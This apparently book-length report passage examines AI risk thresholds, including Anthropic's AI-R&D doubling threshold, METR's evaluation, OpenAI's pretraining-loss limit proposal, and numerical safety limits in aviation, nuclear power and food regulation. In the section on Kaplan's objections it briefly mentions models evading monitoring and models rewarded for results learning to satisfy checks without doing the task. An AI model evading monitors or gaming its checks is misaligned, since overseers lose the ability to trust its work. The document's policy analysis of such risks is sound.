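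Lawmakers also excluded some losses regardless of size. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, so a cyberattack that cuts a bank's market value by $5 billion but destroys only $200 million of property stays below the threshold.

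## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

California's law defines catastrophic harm in deaths and dollars, but it leaves large developers to decide which abilities would make a model dangerous. Several had already done so in voluntary safety policies, using capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

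A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, so it can cover an efficient model that stays below a compute threshold. It doesn't account for how likely harm is. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent crosses the threshold regardless of how many people would try it and whether the police would catch them. A risk threshold would have to account for both.

Most capability thresholds contain no number, and the exceptions tend to compare a model's effect with an earlier baseline. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model could reach the highest category, "Critical", by producing a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a level for models that cut the cost of a serious cyberattack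 at least tenfold. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

### Deciding whether a model has reached a level

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. It hoped that passing a level would also persuade governments and rivals to act. Anthropic (2026) admits that this mostly didn't happen, because the levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected.

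Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a novice with the right facts may still fail in the lab. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct test, in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack with or without a model's help. Suppose 4 of 40 succeed without the model and 8 of 40 with it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the difference is only about 1.25 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Larger trials take longer, and Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

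Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway in May 2025, as a precaution. That is a reasonable way to handle an ambiguous threshold when the safeguards are not too burdensome. The company expected later levels to be harder, and it cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company separated the safeguards it would adopt regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months.

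### Where the factor of two came from

The doubling threshold dates from the October 2024 version of the policy, which stated it in terms of effective training compute. This is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the operations needed counts as a doubling. The threshold was a one-year increase, in the world's most capable model, as large as two average years of growth between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant

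35 × 35 = 1,225

or roughly a thousandfold increase in one year. The company could observe this increase or project it.

Under the plainer wording of the February 2026 version, AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, it adopted the first meaning in version 3.1.

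AI can speed up researchers' work much more than it speeds up AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This does not mean the models were improving 12 times faster. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run, and the idea may not work.

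Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reason for choosing a factor of two. Three years of progress in one year would be as easy to picture as two. An argument for a particular value might start from how long safety work takes. Suppose new generations of models normally arrive nine months apart, and testing each one and building its safeguards takes six months. Safety work would fall behind if progress ran more than 1.5 times as fast as normal. If safety work took four months, the threshold would be 2.25.

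The baseline matters as much as the multiple. Epoch AI found a speedup from April 2024, so a company could report no acceleration compared with 2025 and a near doubling compared with 2023. Better methods and more computing could explain much of that speedup, but Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI.

### How a capability index works

To say that progress has doubled, somebody has to put models on a common scale. The index that Anthropic uses adapts Epoch AI's, which grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues. It relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves should be about

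share solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty solves 50 per cent of the tasks. A model 10 points better solves 73 per cent, and one 20 points better solves 88 per cent. A computer takes all the known scores and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains, not every model has to take every test.

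A benchmark stops being informative once models are far above its difficulty. On the same curve, a model 40 points above the benchmark's difficulty solves 98 per cent of the tasks and a model 50 points above solves 99 per cent, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. So whoever runs the index has to keep adding harder tests.

The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130, and a model that scores 143 isn't 10 per cent more capable. Growth rates are easier to interpret. If scores rise by 10 points one year and 20 the next, the pace has doubled, whatever the size of a point. But this assumes a point represents the same amount of progress throughout the scale.

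Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't recalculate its scores. According to *Epoch AI*, the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

### METR's assessment

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its findings about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed little about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

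The public version of Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said that AI was speeding up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version, which METR also read, as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

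METR's staff had by then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. They published their own estimate on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

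Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this judgement:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models on the AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

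The interval in the first row reflects only uncertainty about each model's score, while the range in the second row comes partly from different assumptions about how difficulty is spread along the scale. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't show whether the pace has doubled.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is below two. The same calculation with the top of the interval gives about 2.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so a regulator who counted only operations would have missed the acceleration.

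Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish, who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

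### Meeting the threshold in advance

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allowed this because expected acceleration counts as well as observed acceleration.

This approach has an advantage for early warning, because an index shows a change of pace only after several models have come out, and by then the company may have been above the threshold for months. Anthropic also did not have to settle whether 1.97 was close enough to two, which it could not have done with the available measurements.

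Nobody outside the company can test the forecast, so another company with the same data could predict slower progress and postpone the finding. Anthropic's decision is some evidence of good faith, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, and investors may welcome news that its products are improving quickly.

### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare models by their pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

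Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model reads a text it did not see in training and gives a probability to each possible next token. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averages the results over the whole text. This average is the loss, and lower is better. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04.

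GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A model that gave every correct token a 37 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.99, and raising that chance to 47 per cent would lower the loss to 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a chance of about 50 per cent.

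Loss avoids the main weakness of training compute, because an equally good predictor has the same loss however few operations its training took.

Deciding where to put the limit is harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 lies just beyond OpenAI's best published result, much as 10^26 operations lay just beyond the largest models of 2023.

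### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December and published his company's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. His main objection is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces his data:

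| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The three-point gap between the first two Sonnets could be noise. Epoch AI gives the second (officially the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) a range of about 130 to 139 on its own version of the index. The OpenAI models are much stronger evidence. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

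Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss was about the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, almost three years earlier, so a limit on loss would have missed nearly all the progress in between. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, however, and a limit would now affect the newest models.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite and it would satisfy any limit.

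Auditors would notice that trick, but the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, causes a less obvious problem. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a test file into 1,000 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, or 800 in total. A rival's model predicts the file equally well, but its tokenizer produces 1,100 tokens, so its loss per token is 800 / 1,100, or about 0.73. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. The companies would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports, and Anthropic used its own code too, so for now outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set.

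The third objection is that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning. That could be more dangerous, because a model rewarded for results may learn to satisfy whatever checks those results instead of doing the task properly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the pause finding better training methods.

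Larsen and colleagues call these unused methods an overhang. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They would still support the proposal if a reasonable third party ran it, because they think the extra time would be useful unless the later jump did more harm than the delay did good. They would prefer to limit progress on algorithms as well, and they suspect that further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

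Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining among the problems with his idea and never proposed using loss alone, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, but somebody would still have to choose a limit for each.

### Companies choosing their own lines

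The usual complaint about these thresholds is that companies choose them, rarely explain the values, and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. The doubling threshold supports all three points. Anthropic chose the factor without publishing a reason for it, publicly reported being below the threshold while privately thinking it might be above, and decided which evidence the public could see.

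No outside body had the data to choose better thresholds than the companies did. Only the companies had loss curves, scores for unreleased models and records of how their researchers used AI. A regulator who picked a multiple in 2024 would also have been guessing, as lawmakers largely were when they set compute thresholds.

This is a good excuse for an imperfect first number, but not for leaving it unexplained. Anthropic could say why it chose two rather than three without revealing anything about how it trains models. More data might narrow METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, but it would not justify the choice, because it would not show how much acceleration a company can safely manage.

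The companies also control how much of the data is available. OpenAI published its loss figures although they help competitors, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. McCandlish's concern about helping other laboratories go faster is serious when the danger is speed itself, but it justifies keeping the evidence from rivals, not from an outside evaluator or a regulator. METR has shown that an evaluator can analyse such evidence in eleven weeks. But METR has no authority to set a threshold, and Anthropic could decline its requests. Anthropic also dropped one planned check, on how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

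## Numerical safety limits in aviation, nuclear power and public health

AI companies mostly choose their own risk thresholds. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared four older industries and found that government agencies there usually define the acceptable level of risk, while companies have to prove that their products meet it. People who want numerical risk limits for AI often cite figures from these industries, but some of those figures have much better support than others.

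### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they put at about 10^-9, or one in a billion, per hour of flight. The figure comes from Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how British regulators arrived at it.

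| Step | Result per flight hour | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe accidents happen about once in a million hours | 10^-6 | Accident experience, rounded to a power of ten |
| Aircraft systems cause about 10 per cent of them | 10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 | A rough estimate |
| Up to 100 different system failures could be catastrophic, and each gets an equal share | 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 | An assumption |

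To check the total of 10^-7, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every system on the aircraft together, which was too much work. Assuming 100 failures gave each one a fixed share of 10^-9, so the engineers working on the flight controls could check their own part without waiting for everybody else.

Other reasonable guesses would have produced a different limit. If systems caused 20 per cent of accidents and there were 50 possible catastrophic failures, the limit would be 4 × 10^-9. With 5 per cent and 500 failures, it would be 10^-10. The derivation also assumes that it was acceptable for new aircraft to be about as dangerous as existing ones. People's willingness to fly was some evidence for this, but accident records can't establish it.

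Engineers cannot directly test whether a failure meets the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour, because a fleet might fly for a billion hours before it happened once. They instead calculate its probability from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can measure. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation holds only if the units fail independently, so manufacturers also look for events that could disable both, such as a fire or a maintenance error.

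A design can meet the 10^-9 limit and still be rejected. A single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second fault has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of occurring during the flight. Their product is 10^-9, but the design is still rejected because the probability of a hidden fault of this kind must not exceed 1 in 1,000. A calculated probability of 10^-9 is also insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

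The FAA says its probability values are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under the full set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service. This service record is now a better argument for 10^-9 than the original derivation, but it supports that number only when combined with the other rules.

The calculation also depends on how serious engineers think a failure would be. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a fault in one sensor could make software push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing classified this failure as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA did so in the 2024 guidance.

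### Nuclear power's 0.1 per cent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had far fewer accidents to count. When it published safety goals for reactors in 1986, it based them on the risks that people living near a plant already faced. For an average person living nearby, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

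Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time. A thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million, or 5 × 10^-7 a year. The NRC reasoned that living near a plant should not add significantly to anybody's risk. This explains why the goal is a small fraction of other risks, but not why the fraction is 0.1 per cent. The NRC settled on that figure after public comments and workshops, in which many industry commenters argued that 1 per cent was more appropriate and that 0.1 per cent would be hard to achieve.

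A risk of 5 in 10 million a year around one plant is too small to measure, so analysts estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the combinations of equipment failures and operator errors that could damage the reactor core, and calculate how often each would occur. They then estimate how often the containment building would also fail and how much radioactive material would escape. Finally, they model how the wind would spread the material, how quickly people would leave, and how many would die.

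The last stage varies from site to site and is very uncertain. Regulators therefore derived simpler figures for the reactor itself, which act as proxies for the health goals. The usual American figures are 10^-4 per reactor-year for core damage and 10^-5 for a large early release of radioactive material. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) To see how such a figure relates to the health goal, suppose that a large early release would kill 3 per cent of the people living nearby:

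10^-5 × 0.03 = 3 × 10^-7 a year

This is below the goal of 5 × 10^-7. If the release killed 10 per cent of them, the same reactor would miss the goal.

Summaries of these figures don't always agree. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a compilation of limits from many industries, gives 10^-5 for a large release in the United States, while Behrens and Özcan give 10^-6. This is probably because the 1986 statement suggested 10^-6 for any large release, and later guidance used 10^-5 for releases early enough to reach people before they could evacuate. Zamalloa-Chion also notes that the absolute risks behind the American figures are based on conditions in the 1980s and that nobody has updated them. A fixed figure of 10^-5 doesn't become stricter as other risks fall, whereas a goal of 0.1 per cent of those risks should.

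Countries with similar reactors have chosen different values. France's figure for core damage is 10^-5 per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the American one.

The NRC explains that its 1986 policy statement on safety goals was not a regulation, so Behrens and Özcan overstate the goals' status when they describe the American figures as requirements that operators must meet. The statement did influence later guidance, including the guidelines for deciding whether to order changes to existing plants. The goals leave out workers and environmental damage. The Fukushima accident of 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt deaths from radiation, so a goal stated in deaths misses much of the harm.

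### How one in a million became a cancer standard

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, US officials found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries, and the resulting scare nearly ruined the growers. The government asked the National Cancer Institute how to decide which levels of such substances were safe. Two of the institute's scientists, Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, answered that no experiment can prove absolute safety. If none of 100 mice develops a tumour, the true risk could still be 4.5 per cent, since the chance of seeing no tumours would then be

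(1 − 0.045)^100 ≈ 0.01

or 1 per cent. To show directly, with 99 per cent confidence, that a dose carried a risk below 1 in 100 million, a laboratory would need about 460 million mice without a tumour.

They proposed calculating a safe dose from a small experiment instead. Their method assumes that risk falls slowly as the dose falls, by one standard deviation on the normal curve for each tenfold reduction. A risk of 4.5 per cent lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below. The necessary reduction in dose is

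10^(5.612 − 1.695) = 10^3.917 ≈ 8,300

so the safe dose is 1/8,300 of the dose the mice received. The slope was deliberately cautious, because most substances showed a steeper fall in the range that experiments could observe. Nobody could check whether the assumption held at much lower doses.

Mantel and Bryan called a risk of 1 in 100 million "virtual safety" and said that the definition was arbitrary. Kelly (1991) reports in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* that when Mantel was asked how he had chosen the figure, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

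The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed such a figure for livestock drugs such as DES, a hormone that made cattle grow faster. Federal law allowed a carcinogenic drug only if it left no residue in the meat, but no laboratory test can detect every trace. The FDA therefore had to decide how small a residue a test must be able to find. In 1973 it proposed Mantel and Bryan's method and their figure of 1 in 100 million. In the 1977 rule it kept the method but changed the figure to 1 in a million.

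*The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of notes that quotes the official notices, includes the FDA's reasons for its choice of risk limit. The agency had concluded that 1 in 100 million was unduly limiting and added little protection for public health. It wanted the highest risk that would not significantly increase human cancer, because Congress had meant to permit some of these drugs. The FDA found it difficult to choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and chose 1 in a million because it was more cautious.

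The hundredfold change in risk changes the permitted dose much less. For the experiment with 100 mice, the safe dose rises roughly sevenfold, from 1/8,300 to about 1/1,100 of the tested dose. The assumed slope between dose and risk matters just as much. If the risk fell by two standard deviations for each tenfold reduction in dose, the safe dose at a risk of 1 in 100 million would be about 1/90 of the tested dose.

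A final rule in December 1987 wrote the one-in-a-million lifetime risk into food law, according to the notes in *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*. The rules were still in force in August 2026, according to *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987) in the eCFR, the government's online legal code.

By then the number had spread to pesticides and hazardous waste. In 1991 Kelly, a toxicologist, asked officials at the agencies using it where it came from, and none knew. One suggested it came from the chance of being hit by lightning, and someone at a federal agency replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions". Kelly traced the number to the FDA and called it completely arbitrary, which is a slight overstatement. The FDA had published reasons for moving away from 1 in 100 million, but those reasons would have supported 1 in 100,000 about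 equally well.

Kelly's more serious criticism is that other agencies misused the number. The FDA had used it as a screening level, below which it considered a risk "essentially zero" and looked no further, and had specifically said that it did not define acceptable risk. Agencies that copied the figure often treated it as the most risk that could remain after a cleanup. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is practically standing still, and then making that the speed limit on the motorway.

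Regulators didn't apply the stricter reading consistently. Kelly cites a review of 132 federal decisions, which found that regulators in practice accepted a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The 1990 federal rules for hazardous waste sites made 1 in a million a "point of departure" and treated risks up to 1 in 10,000 as generally acceptable.

### Britain's tolerability limits

Britain also uses two thresholds with a range between them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, published its thresholds in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell. It later extended the approach to other industries. The thresholds are annual risks of death, and HSE explained them by comparing them with risks people already faced.

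| Annual risk of death | What it marks | Comparable risk at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should normally face | The most dangerous occupations |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that an industry should impose on the public | Dying in a road accident |
| 1 in a million | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable | Everyday hazards such as household gas |

People who tolerate one risk haven't necessarily agreed to another of the same size. Drivers benefit from driving and have some control over the risk, while somebody living beside a chemical plant may have neither. HSE partly allowed for this by setting the public's limit ten times lower than the limit for workers, who are paid and have some choice of job, though the factor of ten is itself a round number chosen by judgement.

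A company whose risk is below the upper limit must still reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), unless the risk is already broadly acceptable. British courts have interpreted this as requiring the company to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a factory exposes 20 workers to an annual risk of death of 1 in 5,000 each, which is five times lower than the limit. A new guard on a machine would cut the risk to 1 in 20,000 and last for 20 years. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

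20 × (1/5,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = 0.06

If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the guard is worth £120,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the guard if it cost £200,000. Under ALARP the company would probably have to buy it at that price, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so. If the guard cost £2 million, the company could refuse.

Unlike the four-fifths ratio, the duty gives companies a reason to keep improving after they pass the cutoff. But it is less predictable, because the law doesn't define how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. In Behrens and Özcan's account of British nuclear regulation, numerical thresholds play a fairly small part. Operators submit a safety case describing the hazards and what they have done about them, and the regulator judges each plant individually. In Kaplow's terms, Britain combines a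 rule at the upper limit with a standard below it.

The limits in the table apply to one person's risk, so they don't distinguish a plant that might kill 100 people at once from one that might kill the same number in separate accidents. HSE added another criterion for large accidents. It would tolerate at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. This criterion includes a probability, unlike California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

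### What the better-founded limits have in common

Regulators can check a limit much more easily if they have accident records to compare it with. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours in total. If one type of catastrophic failure has a probability of 10^-9 per hour, it will happen in the fleet about once every 330 years. If there are 100 such types, one of them will happen about every three years. So the airline industry can find out within a decade or so if the total failure rate is far too high, even though it can't check the rate for each type.

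Nuclear regulators have to wait much longer for enough accident data to test their calculations. The United States has about 95 power reactors, and if each had a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per year, the country would expect one core damage accident in about a century. It would have a 75 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. If the frequency were three times as high, that chance would still be more than 40 per cent, so 30 years without an accident is weak evidence that the calculations are right.

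The cancer figure can't be checked against recorded cases. If a substance gave each of 330 million Americans an extra lifetime risk of one in a million, it would cause about 330 cancers over several decades. On Kelly's figure of a one in three lifetime risk from all causes, about 110 million of the same people would get cancer anyway. HSE, by contrast, could count workplace and road deaths each year and see whether its comparisons still held.

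A usable limit also needs a fixed unit of exposure. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers flight hours to flights or departures, because time exposed to a risk is easier to relate to the rest of life. But if every flight carries the same risk, mostly at take-off and landing, an aircraft that makes half-hour trips has 20 times the hourly risk of one that makes ten-hour trips. The choice of unit therefore matters for electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. The federation says Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply a limit of 10^-9 per hour to them.

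Different standards can look identical if their units are ignored. The FDA and Britain's HSE both use a risk of one in a million, but the FDA's is over a lifetime and HSE's is per year. Over 70 years, the British figure adds up to about 1 in 14,000, which is 70 times the American one.

Engineers must also be able to separate the ways a system can fail. They can list the faults that would disable an aircraft's flight controls and estimate how often each occurs. The FAA doesn't require such estimates, or use the 10^-9 limit, for some cabin safety equipment, such as emergency lighting, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that no one can determine their probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

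Regulators can refuse approval, which gives companies a reason to do this analysis properly. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner without a certificate, and after the 737 MAX crashes the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Nuclear operators need a licence to build, run or dismantle a plant, and regulators can withdraw it. In both industries the company has to produce evidence of safety, so missing evidence counts against approval. The FDA could also refuse to approve a drug for cattle, but that didn't show whether 1 in a million was a better limit than 1 in 10,000.

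## Whether safety limits from other industries transfer to advanced AI

The argument for giving AI a numerical safety limit like those in aviation or nuclear power has four premises:

1. Society already limits the risk of death from technology.
2. Advanced AI is a technology that could cause deaths.
3. The same limits should apply whatever causes the deaths.
4. Somebody can estimate the risk from AI well enough to compare it with a limit.

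If these are all true, a regulator can take an existing figure, such as a one-in-a-million risk of death per person per year, and make AI companies show that they meet it.

### Which limit, and for which deaths

Society limits these risks, but not consistently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the limits that different industries and countries set for an accident that kills 1,000 people. The acceptable probability ranges from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year, a factor of 100,000. Under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, 10^-6 is acceptable, while under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, 10^-9 is unacceptable. Scope may explain some of that gap, because a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole country's lorries. Regulators agree more about the risk to a single person, and many use a limit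 of one in a million a year.

A limit on deaths from AI has to specify which deaths count. The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour covers failures of the aircraft's own systems but not hijackings, which are a matter for the police. Many of the deaths that people fear from AI would come from someone misusing a model that works properly. Some critics compare AI models to electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee every use and aren't responsible for what customers do with it.

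Koessler and colleagues reply that courts routinely deal with this problem, since causing harm does not by itself make someone liable. A regulator could, for example, count harm to users and harm from attacks that a model assists, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs. The period a limit covers also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

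There is a case for applying the same limits regardless of what causes the deaths. A death in a cyberattack on a hospital is as bad as a death in a plane crash, and measuring both in the same units helps a government spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Most regulators also seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. Shipping regulators, for example, estimated from aviation how much benefit society expects for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

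But treating deaths equally doesn't require equal limits. Britain already sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers, and the reasons for that difference, benefit and consent, matter for AI too. An AI model might speed up medical research, but it might also help somebody kill people in a country where nobody agreed to its release. Treating deaths equally still supports a weaker rule. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts this rule, which is that an AI company that departs significantly from other industries' norms should justify and document the departure.

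### Using a risk limit to choose a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies, and eventually regulators, to state how much risk is too much and use that figure to help choose capability thresholds. They don't ask companies to adopt the aviation figure. A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself. A company that sets only capability thresholds may tolerate ten times as much risk from biological weapons as from cyberattacks without noticing. Choosing a risk threshold before estimating the risk also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever level it found is acceptable. But risk is much harder to estimate than capability.

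The link between the two is a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that 50 groups a year would attempt one, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without the model. If the model tripled each group's chance, the added risk would be

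50 × (3 − 1) × 10^-6 = 10^-4

so the capability threshold would be the ability to triple a group's chance of success. But if 500 groups would try, a model that raised each group's chance by only 20 per cent would reach the same limit. A tenfold error in a number that nobody outside the intelligence services can check would turn a sensible threshold into a very lax one.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This use needs much less accuracy than a strict limit does, because even a rough estimate can show that a capability threshold is a hundred times too lax. But it also lets companies keep a threshold that looks too lax if they have good reasons to distrust the estimate, and a company that wants to release a model will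 often find such reasons.

The framework by Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, is stricter. A company sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it must not exceed, and translates it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the model, such as its score on a hacking test, and one for the safeguards. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 successful attacks a year, and a model with a certain score would lead to 0.2 a year without safeguards. The safeguards must then stop 95 per cent of those attacks. If the best available ones stop only 80 per cent, the company must pause development.

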